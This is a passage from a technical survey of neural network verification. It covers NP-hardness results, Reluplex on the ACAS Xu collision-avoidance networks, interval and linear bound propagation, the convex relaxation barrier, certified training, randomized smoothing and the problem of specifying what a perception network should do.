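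Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that the problem is NP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and only four ReLUs per layer. Their construction encodes all the truth values of a formula as the digits of one base-4 number, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment true, false, true becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. The digits 0 and 2 never occur, which leaves gaps between the valid numbers. A continuous function such as a ReLU network can use these gaps to read one digit at a time. The problem has a fast algorithm for one ReLU per layer, and the cases of two and three are open.

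Few inputs do make the problem easier if the network is also shallow. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions in which it is linear, and with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n ReLUs in each hidden layer, the number of regions grows at most like

$$n^{(\ell - 1)\,d}$$

If d and ℓ are fixed, this is a polynomial in n, and a verifier can check the regions one by one. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that no algorithm does essentially better in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. For a network with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, the expression gives about 10⁵¹, which is far fewer than the 2 × 10⁹⁰ on/off patterns but still far too many to enumerate.

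Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves that the difficulty of exact verification does not depend on weights fitting together precisely. He adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 to every weight and bias of a network with one hidden layer, whose original weights lie between −1 and 1. To make the network withstand the noise, he starts from 3-SAT formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. The gap between the network's highest output and the permitted limit then grows in proportion to the number of clauses, m, and the noise changes the right answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). A sound and complete verifier that was fast on average over the noise, for every original network, would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for 3-SAT. Soltanalian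 says that his theorem does not cover typical trained networks. It shows that random noise in the weights would not be enough to make them easy to verify, but training may still give them some more specific structure that does.

A further problem arises when a system uses its network repeatedly in a closed loop. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study a simplified loop in which a network with four ReLUs per layer receives its own output as its next input, and ask whether that output ever enters a given region. If the number of rounds is at most about the length of the problem's description, the question is NP-complete. If the limit on rounds is written in binary, it can be exponentially larger than its number of digits, and provably no polynomial-time algorithm can answer the question. With no limit, the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers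 it correctly in every case. The proof builds networks that simulate arbitrary computer programs and store their memory in the digits of real numbers. A physical controller has finite precision and therefore finitely many states, so the undecidability does not carry over literally. The results still suggest that proving something about a long run of a system can be much harder than proving something about a single use of its network.

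### The aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu originally used a table of more than 2 gigabytes that listed the best manoeuvre for each situation. Certified aircraft hardware has limited memory, so engineers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which it appears, its direction of flight, and the speeds of both aircraft. A separate network handles each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft are no longer vertically separated. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system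 chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot exclude a failure between the simulated points. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

| Situation and required advice | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" is at most 1500 | 45 | proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
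| 2. Intruder distant and much slower: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower: never "clear" | 42 | proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
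| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder near, previous advice "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, in a different network from property 6: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

The 41 proofs of property 1 took about 1.5 million splits, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of ReLU states. The average depth of nested splits was at most 69 for each of the ten properties, so on average Reluplex did not have to guess the states of most of the 300 ReLUs. Earlier dedicated tools had verified networks with at most 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

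The two refutations had different causes. For property 8, the counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove it. For property 2, the engineers decided the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so "clear" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The fault was in the specification, which shows that engineers can get a requirement wrong even when every term in it has an exact meaning.

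Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one network, around five arbitrary input points. Around one point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changing each input value by up to 0.01 never alters the advice, but about four hours to prove it for changes of up to 0.1. A larger region usually leaves more ReLUs undecided. Around another point, Reluplex found a change of up to 0.05 that altered the advice and proved that no change of up to 0.025 did. The researchers also tried to prove that nearby points produce similar scores everywhere in the input space. This requires two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and they succeeded only on small networks.

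Property 3 shows why these networks were such good candidates for a proof. Its input condition P is

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- angle to the intruder within 0.06 radians of straight ahead
- intruder's heading at least 3.10 radians from the aircraft's own, so almost directly opposite
- own speed at least 980 feet per second
- intruder's speed at least 960 feet per second

and its output condition Q is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. The inputs are five physical quantities, and every combination within the limits describes a possible encounter. The requirement refers only to these quantities and the advisories. Two of the three barriers that Seshia and colleagues describe are therefore absent: the input has few dimensions, and nobody has to define what an intruder looks like. Only the size of the network remains, and with about 13,000 parameters these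 networks are thousands of times smaller than the largest that Seshia and colleagues used for the emergency brake.

The proofs assume that the five measurements are correct, and they cover only the network's advice. Katz and colleagues leave it to future work to prove that an aircraft following that advice avoids a collision. If a camera had to supply the distance and the angle, the input would be high-dimensional and the perception task would be hard to specify formally.

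## 2018 to 2026: Bounds in place of exact answers

Reluplex verified networks with 300 ReLUs, but networks that classify images have many thousands. To handle these, researchers began computing a wider range that is certain to contain a network's output, instead of the exact range. A wider range is often good enough. If the output must stay below 0.6, an upper bound of 0.55 proves that it does, even when the true maximum is 0.5.

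A network with a single input x between −1 and 1 shows how the methods differ:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

The task is to prove that the output y is below 0.6. The output is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1, so the property is true. Nobody can graph the output of a large network this way, so a verifier has to work through the layers one at a time.

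### Intervals

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. If the values entering a layer lie between l and u, then the layer's results before the ReLUs lie between

$$\hat{l} = W^{+} l + W^{-} u + b \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{u} = W^{+} u + W^{-} l + b$$

where W⁺ contains the positive weights, W⁻ the negative ones, and each has zeros elsewhere. Applying ReLU to both limits gives the limits for the next layer. This takes little more work than running the network twice, however many inputs it has.

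In the example, the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The second ReLU's input lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. The upper bound on y is therefore 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. This is too high because interval arithmetic bounds each term separately, even though both depend on the same x.

### Triangles, lines and zonotopes

A tighter method records how each ReLU's output depends on its input. Let the input s lie between a negative l and a positive u, and let z be the output. The graph of the ReLU is then a bent line, and the smallest convex region that contains it (a region with no dents) is a triangle:

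$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge s, \qquad z \le \frac{u\,(s - l)}{u - l}$$

All three conditions are linear, so the problem becomes one linear program with no cases to split. A mixed-integer solver uses the same triangle when it lets the switch δ take fractional values.

For the first ReLU in the example, the upper side of the triangle is (x + 1)/2. The second ReLU is at least 0 and at least x − 0.5. Together these give

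$$y \le \frac{x + 1}{2} - 2\max(0,\ x - 0.5)$$

The right-hand side is largest at x = 0.5, where it is 0.75. This improves on 1 but still does not prove the property.

To get the limits l and u for every neuron as tight as possible, a verifier would have to solve two linear programs per neuron, and practical networks can have millions of neurons. Linear bound propagation, which includes the method CROWN and its successors, avoids linear programs altogether. It replaces the two lower sides of the triangle with a single line z ≥ αs, where α is between 0 and 1. It then works backwards from the output, substituting the upper line for each ReLU with a positive coefficient and the lower line for each ReLU with a negative one, until only the inputs remain. In the example,

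$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} - 2\alpha(x - 0.5) = (0.5 - 2\alpha)\,x + 0.5 + \alpha$$

For x between −1 and 1, this is at most |0.5 − 2α| + 0.5 + α. The bound is 3 with α = 1, 1 with α = 0 and 0.75 with α = 0.25, so a good slope gives the same bound as the triangle in this example. Early methods set the slopes by a fixed rule. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, adjusts them by gradient ascent on a graphics processor until the bound stops improving.

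Abstract interpretation reaches similar bounds from another direction. It is an older technique for analysing ordinary programs, in which the analyst replaces each number with a set of possible numbers and each operation with one that maps sets to sets without losing any possible result. AI2, which Timon Gehr and colleagues published in 2018, applied it to neural networks. A common choice of set is the zonotope, a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by an unknown e between −1 and 1. In the example, x is simply e₁, and the two ReLUs become

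$$0.25 + 0.5e_1 + 0.25e_2 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.0625 + 0.25e_1 + 0.1875e_3$$

where e₂ and e₃ stand for the error of each approximation. Subtracting twice the second from the first cancels e₁ and leaves 0.125 + 0.25e₂ − 0.375e₃, which lies between −0.5 and 0.75. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that such a zonotope amounts to linear bounds whose upper and lower lines have the same slope. Two current tools, PyRAT and CORA, rely on zonotopes, as their developers explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

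### Branch and bound

With a bound of 0.75 and a limit of 0.6, these methods can only answer "unknown". Branch and bound then splits the problem into cases and computes new bounds in each. Splitting the example on the sign of x gives two cases:

- If x ≤ 0, both ReLUs are off and y is 0.
- If x ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs exactly x, so y is at most x − 2 max(0, x − 0.5). This is largest at x = 0.5, where it is 0.5.

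Both bounds are below 0.6, which completes the proof.

A verifier of this kind is complete for ReLU networks. In the worst case it has to check every on/off pattern, as expected for an NP-complete problem, but good bounds settle many cases long before all the ReLUs are fixed. α,β-CROWN adds each split condition to the linear bound with a weight β and optimises these weights together with the slopes α, so it can compute bounds without calling a linear-program solver for each case.

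A verifier can also split the input range instead of the ReLUs. If the range from −1 to 1 is split at 0.59 and 0.77, even plain intervals are enough to prove the example. On the middle piece, the first ReLU is at most 0.77 and the second is at least 0.09, so y is at most 0.59. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks. Splitting inputs suits the aircraft networks, which have only five inputs, far better than networks that take the pixels of an image.

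Developers continue to reduce the number of cases. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the limits on the neurons' values in the rest. The team reports in Kaulen et al. that this cut problem size and running time by more than half on networks that serve as stability proofs for controllers.

### The convex relaxation barrier

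Branching takes a lot of computation, so it would help if better bounds made it unnecessary. Salman and colleagues examined what bounds can achieve without branching. They showed that almost all the fast methods of the time, including intervals, zonotopes and CROWN, replace each nonlinear layer separately with a convex region that contains its graph. For ReLU networks, the best method of this kind is a linear program that uses a triangle for every ReLU and takes the limits l and u from further linear programs.

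Another group of methods works with the dual problem, which replaces the constraints with weighted penalties for violating them. Any choice of weights gives a valid bound, and the method searches for the weights that give the best one. Salman and colleagues proved that for ReLU and most other common functions, the best dual bound equals the best bound from the convex regions, a shared limit they call the convex relaxation barrier.

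To find out whether the barrier matters in practice, they computed the best triangle bound for a range of small networks, using a cluster of 1,000 machines and more than 22 years of processor time. They compared the results with those of a fast method by Wong and Kolter and a mixed-integer solver limited to an hour per problem. The table shows their results for three networks that classify handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and robust error is the share of test images for which changing each pixel value by at most ε can produce a wrong label.

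| How the network was trained | ε | Robust error is at least | At most (mixed-integer) | At most (best triangle) | At most (fast method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To be verifiable | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network trained on adversarial examples, the best triangle bound proves only that at most 61.59 percent of the images have an adversarial example nearby, while the mixed-integer solver proves that at most 34.37 percent do. The relaxation itself therefore accounts for at least 27 percentage points of uncertainty. Computing the best triangle bound took an enormous amount of computation but lowered the fast method's bound by only about 10 points. For the network trained to be verifiable, the best triangle bound is within 3 points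 of the exact answer, so how much the barrier matters depends heavily on the network.

Salman and colleagues also estimated the largest ε for which the label cannot change, using ten images each of handwritten digits and from CIFAR-10. On the digits, the largest ε they could prove safe for networks trained normally or on adversarial examples was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest change that let an attack succeed. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. These ratios are weaker evidence than the table because the attack may have missed smaller changes that also alter the label.

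### Ways past the barrier

In the running example, the triangle bound of 0.75 requires the first ReLU to output 0.75 and the second to output 0 at x = 0.5. Each value fits its own triangle, but the two cannot occur together. The output of a ReLU never changes by more than its input does, so

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5) \le 0.5$$

Adding this constraint gives y ≤ 0.5 − ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ 0.5 and proves the property without any split. Because the constraint links two neurons, it lies outside the scheme that Salman and colleagues analysed. It is a cutting plane, an inequality that excludes impossible points but no possible ones. α,β-CROWN uses cutting planes through two extensions, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. But there are far more groups of neurons than neurons, so the verifier has to search for useful constraints. Each one it adds also increases the computation needed for every later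 bound.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier while still treating neurons one at a time, by relaxing each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. Take z = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1. The triangle relaxation only requires z ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2, which allows z = 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, although the true value is 0. The inequalities z ≤ x₁ + 1 and z ≤ x₂ + 1 also hold for all allowed inputs, and the second forces z to be 0 at that point. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, so the algorithms generate only those that improve the bound. On standard benchmark networks, a fast version of the method verified more than the best possible triangle bound could.

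A third approach, semidefinite programming, uses quadratic constraints that can relate any two neurons. Salman and colleagues note that their scheme does not cover it, and they did not see how to extend semidefinite programming to other common network operations, such as taking the maximum of several values.

### Training networks to be verifiable

The mixed-integer solver finished within its time limit only on the networks trained to be verifiable, which suggests changing the network instead of the verifier. Ordinary adversarial training makes attacks less successful but leaves the network hard to verify. It trains on images altered by an attack such as projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each image in the direction that increases the network's error while keeping it within the permitted distance. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez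 Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained five networks this way and tried to verify each on ten images, but obtained no proofs within the limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

Certified training uses an upper bound on the worst possible error instead. Surprisingly, training with intervals, the loosest bounds, has produced better networks than training with tighter ones. Melis and colleagues report that this is because tighter bounds make the training objective discontinuous and hard to optimise. Training also changes the network until the interval bounds become fairly tight. Intervals are loose where terms cancel, as in the running example, so interval training presumably favours networks with little cancellation. That restricts what a network can compute, and may be one reason such networks classify ordinary images poorly.

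The best recent methods therefore combine the two kinds of training. A simple version minimises

$$(1 - w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{interval}}$$

where the first term is the error on an attacked image and the second is the interval bound on the worst error. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets w to 0.004 for CIFAR-10 when each pixel value may change by 2/255, and to 0.5 when it may change by 8/255. The combined objective is no longer an upper bound on the worst error, so training alone proves nothing. After training, De Palma tries intervals, CROWN and an attack on each test image. If all three are inconclusive, he runs branch and bound for up to ten minutes.

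Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network of the same design trained on adversarial examples. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to reproduce the values in the teacher's second-to-last layer. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains it to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities. The table compares them with SortNet, an earlier network with a specialised architecture. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the label stays correct under every allowed change.

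| Images | Allowed change per value | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32 × 32, 10 classes) | 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| | | CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| | | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| | | CC-Dist | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| TinyImageNet (64 × 64, 200 classes) | 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% |
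| | | CC-Dist | 43.78% | 27.88% |
| ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64, 1,000 classes | 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.17% | 13.96% |

These are the best results that De Palma and Melis and colleagues list for deterministic proofs without extra training data. They may be slightly optimistic, because De Palma chose his training settings on the same images he used for evaluation. He says earlier work did the same.

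Verifiable networks have much lower ordinary accuracy. A standard network reaches about 95 percent on CIFAR-10. The teachers of Melis and colleagues reach 88.67 percent when trained for changes of 2/255 and 73.55 percent for 8/255, and their verifiable students score another 9 and 20 points lower, respectively. On the reduced ImageNet images, De Palma's teacher reaches 40.30 percent and the student 28.17 percent. Both papers use a small seven-layer network, but De Palma's largest verification run still took about 12 days.

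Better verifiers could raise these certified accuracies only a little. As *LiST* (2026) explains, true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. For the AD-CERT network trained for changes of 8/255, a strong set of attacks fails on 36.69 percent of the test images, and the verifier proves 35.84 percent safe, which leaves less than one point undecided. The remaining problem is training a network that is both accurate and robust, and progress has been slow for changes of this size. Plain interval training reaches 35.28 percent in a recent benchmark, about half a point less. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations here, since SortNet does much better.

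SortNet belongs to a family of networks whose design limits how much they can stretch distances. Szegedy and colleagues got a uselessly large bound when they multiplied such limits for AlexNet's layers. If every layer is built so that it cannot stretch distances at all, the product is at most 1. More generally, suppose a network stretches Euclidean distances by at most a factor L, and the highest score for an image exceeds the second highest by m. Then no change smaller than

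$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can alter the label. The proof requires running the network once. The drawback, according to *LiST*, is that such a rigid constraint often prevents the network from producing large enough differences between scores.

*LipNeXt* (2026) trains networks of this family with around a billion parameters on ImageNet. It reports that they improve on earlier networks of the same kind by 8 percent for Euclidean changes of up to 1 and by 3 percent for changes of up to 36/255. On a subset of 400 classes, accuracy kept improving as the networks grew deeper and wider. A large number of parameters therefore does not prevent a proof of this kind of property if the network is designed for such proofs from the start.

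### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can provide a guarantee for a classifier of any size or design because it uses only the network's outputs. It adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent label. The noise for each pixel value is drawn independently from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation σ. The guarantee applies to this whole procedure, called the smoothed classifier, not to the network alone.

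Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. Let p₁ be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most frequent label, and p₂ the probability of the second most frequent. Let q(p) be the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The label then cannot change within the Euclidean distance

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\,\big(q(p_1) - q(p_2)\big)$$

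The proof compares noisy copies of the original image with noisy copies of a changed image at distance r. The two distributions overlap, so the network's answers on one limit its answers on the other. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies that receive the original label from the rest, and those copies lie on the side facing away from the changed image. The probability of that label then falls to the probability that a standard normal variable is below q(p₁) − r/σ. The probability of the second label can rise at most to the probability that such a variable is below q(p₂) + r/σ. These two bounds become equal when r reaches R.

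For instance, with σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, R is about 1.16, on a scale where each pixel value lies between 0 and 1.

Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it from samples. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, they can be 99.9 percent confident that p₁ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. The guarantee is therefore statistical, and weaker than a proof that covers every case with certainty. It also takes a lot of computation, because the system must run the network on many noisy copies of every image it classifies.

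The noise also makes images harder to recognise, so some methods first remove it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that works with the internal representations of an already trained network. The paper reports that only diffusion-based methods achieve higher certified accuracy on ImageNet, and that its own method is 9 to 12 times faster than they are.

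### Why dimension weakens the guarantee

If all d pixel values change by t, the Euclidean distance is t√d. A radius R therefore only guarantees that the label stays the same when all pixel values change at once by up to R/√d. The table gives this change in grey levels, the 255 steps between the lowest and highest pixel value.

| Colour image | Number of values d | Change in every value that R = 1 covers | R needed to cover 8 grey levels |
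|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 4.6 grey levels | 1.7 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.66 grey levels | 12.2 |
| 1000 × 600 | 1,800,000 | 0.19 grey levels | 42.1 |

For the 224 by 224 image, R = 1 covers moving a single value from one end of the scale to the other, but not changing every value by one grey level. To cover a change of 8 grey levels in every value with p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, σ would have to be about 5.2, roughly five times the full range of a pixel value.

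Gaussian noise suits Euclidean distance, so researchers looked for another kind of noise that would work better for the largest change per value. Three papers from 2020 show that no choice of noise avoids the dependence on dimension. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, consider noise that guarantees robustness for every possible base classifier. If the guarantee is to cover changes of up to ε in every value, then for 99 percent of the pixel values the average squared noise must be at least a constant times

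$$d\,\varepsilon^2\,\frac{1 - \delta}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the gap between the scores of the two leading classes. The typical size of the noise thus has to grow in proportion to √d. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves a matching limit for methods that use only the probability of a correct answer under noise. They cannot usefully guarantee more than a constant times 1/√d per value, and Gaussian noise already achieves this rate. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches the same conclusion for several families of noise, including Laplacian and uniform noise.

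Blum and colleagues infer that, for sufficiently large images, the noise drowns out the useful information and the smoothed classifier becomes trivial. This inference depends on what the additional pixels show. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) recounts an argument by Cohen and colleagues that larger images tolerate more noise. Suppose we double an image's width and height by repeating each pixel. Averaging each block of four copies then halves the noise, so a classifier can handle twice as large a σ. R and √d both double, so the guarantee per value stays the same when the new pixels are redundant. If the label depends on fine detail, however, averaging destroys that detail.

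Later methods are designed to avoid the assumptions behind these limits. Double sampling adds a second noise distribution, which gives more information about the network than a single probability does. Another approach projects images onto a lower-dimensional space before adding noise, because real images are thought to occupy only a small part of the space of all possible pixel arrays. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) divides each image into two smaller ones, smooths them separately and derives a Euclidean guarantee for the original. This improves the guarantee by a constant factor, but the number of values in each smaller image still grows with the resolution. Projection could help more, but only if the lower-dimensional space preserves the information needed for classification.

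## 2016 to 2026: Saying what a perception network should do

Certified training and randomized smoothing can guarantee that a network gives similar images the same label, but not that the label is right. To prove that the label is right, a verifier needs an output condition Q that describes the right answer for every allowed image, and nobody has such a condition for perception.

### Why nobody has a definition

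Some neural networks are easy to specify. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 paper by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, surveys properties one might want to prove about networks. One of its examples is a network that learns to sort a list. The output must be in ascending order and contain exactly the same numbers as the input. This specification covers every list and applies equally to a human-written sorting program.

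Checking the answer to a yes-or-no question about an image is as hard as answering it, whereas checking the result of a sort is much easier than sorting. If someone wrote a formula over 1.8 million pixel values that was true exactly when they showed a pedestrian, a computer could evaluate it. The formula would then be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the car could use it in place of the network. Engineers train networks because they don't know how to write such a formula. They would need one just as much to verify a hand-programmed detector.

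A definition could instead refer to the street, so that the right answer is "pedestrian" when a person is in front of the camera. This is closer to what people mean, but the network receives only the image, so a proof would also need a model of how street scenes produce images. Someone would still have to decide the borderline cases for every kind of road user.

None of this proves that a definition is impossible. Partial specifications, which constrain the network's outputs without determining every one, also remain possible.

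### Labelled data as a specification

Machine learning uses examples in place of a definition. A collection of m labelled images amounts to the requirement

$$f(x_1) = y_1, \quad f(x_2) = y_2, \quad \dots, \quad f(x_m) = y_m$$

A program that stores the m images with their labels and answers "no pedestrian" to everything else satisfies all m conditions.

Training does not even enforce these conditions. In the notation of Seshia and colleagues, it looks for weights w that minimise

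$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(w, (x_i, y_i)\big) + \lambda R(w)$$

where ℓ measures the error on one example and R(w) is smaller for simpler networks. Because the sum is an average, small improvements on many images can outweigh a large error on one.

Labelled images kept out of training can support a statistical claim about a network's error rate. If the network labels 10,000 of them without an error, and they are independent random draws from the images that the car will encounter, we can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.03 percent. At 30 images per second, that rate would still mean a wrong label about every two minutes.

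The claim also depends heavily on the assumption that the test images resemble those on the road. Wing proposes stating this assumption explicitly in the proof, as a description D of the data that includes data nobody has seen yet. A property then has to hold only for the distributions of images that occur in the real world. But someone has to specify that class of distributions, and Wing leaves open how to do so for large real-world datasets that fit no common statistical model.

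Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, suggests specification mining, in which an algorithm infers a logical specification from data. The inferred specification applies to all inputs, but it generalises from examples and may be wrong about other inputs, just as the network may be.

### Properties that compare answers

The 2018 survey sorts the properties that researchers had tried to prove, or might want to, into ten overlapping classes:

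| Class | What it requires |
|---|---|
| System-level | The whole system behaves as required, for instance a car keeps its distance |
| Robustness | Similar inputs get similar answers |
| Input-output relation | If the input satisfies P, the output satisfies Q |
| Semantic invariance | Inputs that differ only in an irrelevant way get the same answer |
| Monotonicity | The output never moves the wrong way, for instance a higher income never hurts a loan application |
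| Fairness | Attributes such as race or sex do not improperly influence the decision |
| Distributional assumptions | Inputs come from a stated probability distribution |
| Coverage | A set of tests exercises stated conditions |
| Temporal | A network with memory produces an acceptable sequence of outputs |
| Learning algorithm | The training program correctly implements the intended method |

Several of these avoid defining a pedestrian by comparing two answers of the same network. Local robustness does this around one chosen image. Global robustness extends it to every pair of inputs:

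$$\text{for all } x_1, x_2: \quad \mu(x_1 - x_2) < \beta \;\Rightarrow\; f(x_1) \approx f(x_2)$$

Here μ measures the size of a change, β is a limit, and ≈ means that answers are similar in some sense. Katz and colleagues could prove such a property only for small networks.

If "similar" means "the same label", no useful classifier can satisfy this formula. If a classifier labels image a "pedestrian" and image b "no pedestrian", moving every pixel value of a towards b by one grey level at a time turns a into b in at most 255 steps. The label must change at one of those steps. The images just before and after that step differ by at most one grey level in any pixel value but have different labels. The argument works for any classifier that uses both labels, including a perfect one. On continuous inputs it works for any β above zero, provided the input space is connected, meaning one can get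 from any input to any other without a jump.

There are several ways to weaken the property. The specification can require only that the network's scores change gradually, which permits the label to flip where two scores are nearly equal. It can let the classifier answer "unsure" and count that answer as similar to both labels. Or it can apply the formula only to realistic images, in the hope that a gap separates the classes. But this would require a description of realistic images, and the gap may not exist. For example, as a person steps out from behind a van, a camera could record a gradual sequence of real images that starts with no visible pedestrian and ends with one.

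Semantic invariance has a similar difficulty. It divides the inputs into classes X₁, X₂ and so on, and requires

$$\text{for every } i \text{ and all } x, x' \in X_i: \quad f(x) = f(x')$$

Seshia and colleagues use the example of a car detector that should give the same answer when a car in the image moves or changes size. Shrinking the car by one percent should not change the answer. But if each such reduction keeps the image in the same class, repeated shrinking produces images in that class where the car is too small to see. Whoever draws up the classes therefore has to decide at what size a car stops counting, which is part of the definition that the property was meant to avoid.

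In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) found no consensus on what robustness to attacks means and proposed a general definition. An altered image counts as a failure if it belongs to a set of admissible images, is close enough to the original, and changes the network's answer in a specified way. In the search by Szegedy and colleagues, for example, the admissible images are all arrays of values between 0 and 1, and closeness is measured by Euclidean distance. A more realistic requirement might admit only darkened or partly covered versions of a photograph. The definition covers both because the user chooses the admissible images and the distance measure.

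### Scenes instead of pixels

Distance between pixel values is a poor guide to whether two images mean the same thing. If a white car on dark asphalt moves sideways by the width of one pixel, some values at its edges may change by 200 grey levels, though the scene is almost the same. Adversarial noise changes every value by only a few levels but may not correspond to any physical change in a street. In his 2021 lecture, Seshia asks whether such noise can occur in practice and how it would affect the system that contains the network.

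To tie robustness to the scene, Seshia and colleagues introduce a semantic feature space. Each point s in this space describes a scene, for instance by the positions of the cars and pedestrians, their colours, the shape of the road and the time of day. A renderer R turns the description into an image, x = R(s). Semantic robustness is then the requirement

$$\text{for all } s, s': \quad s \approx s' \;\Rightarrow\; f(R(s)) \approx f(R(s'))$$

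A scene description may need only a few dozen numbers, compared with 1.8 million pixel values for an image. The renderer also supplies an input condition P, which admits only images of the form R(s) and so excludes static. Searching over scenes for failures is therefore practical.

A renderer even makes it possible to specify correctness. The description s already records whether there is a pedestrian and where, so the requirement can be that f(R(s)) agrees with s. Nobody has to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, because the programmer has in effect defined one by choosing which three-dimensional models carry that label. The programmer still has to decide when a partly hidden pedestrian counts as visible, but can do this by setting a numerical threshold, such as a minimum share of the body that the van leaves uncovered.

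A proof of this kind covers only the images that the renderer R can produce. If R never draws pedestrians with umbrellas, the proof does not cover them. If R makes wet asphalt too dull, the proof covers images that differ from what a camera would record. Seshia and colleagues wrote in 2018 that much more work was needed to characterise semantic feature spaces and the rendering process.

Semantic robustness can also fail for the same reason as global robustness. Positions vary continuously, so the pedestrian can move out from behind the van in arbitrarily small steps, and at some step a classifier with two labels must change its answer. The survey deliberately leaves the relation s ≈ s′ open. Choosing it so that it never links two scenes with different right answers requires knowing the right answers.

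### Specifying the whole car

A requirement on the whole car avoids many of these decisions. The survey's version of the distance requirement for the emergency brake applies only while the car is moving:

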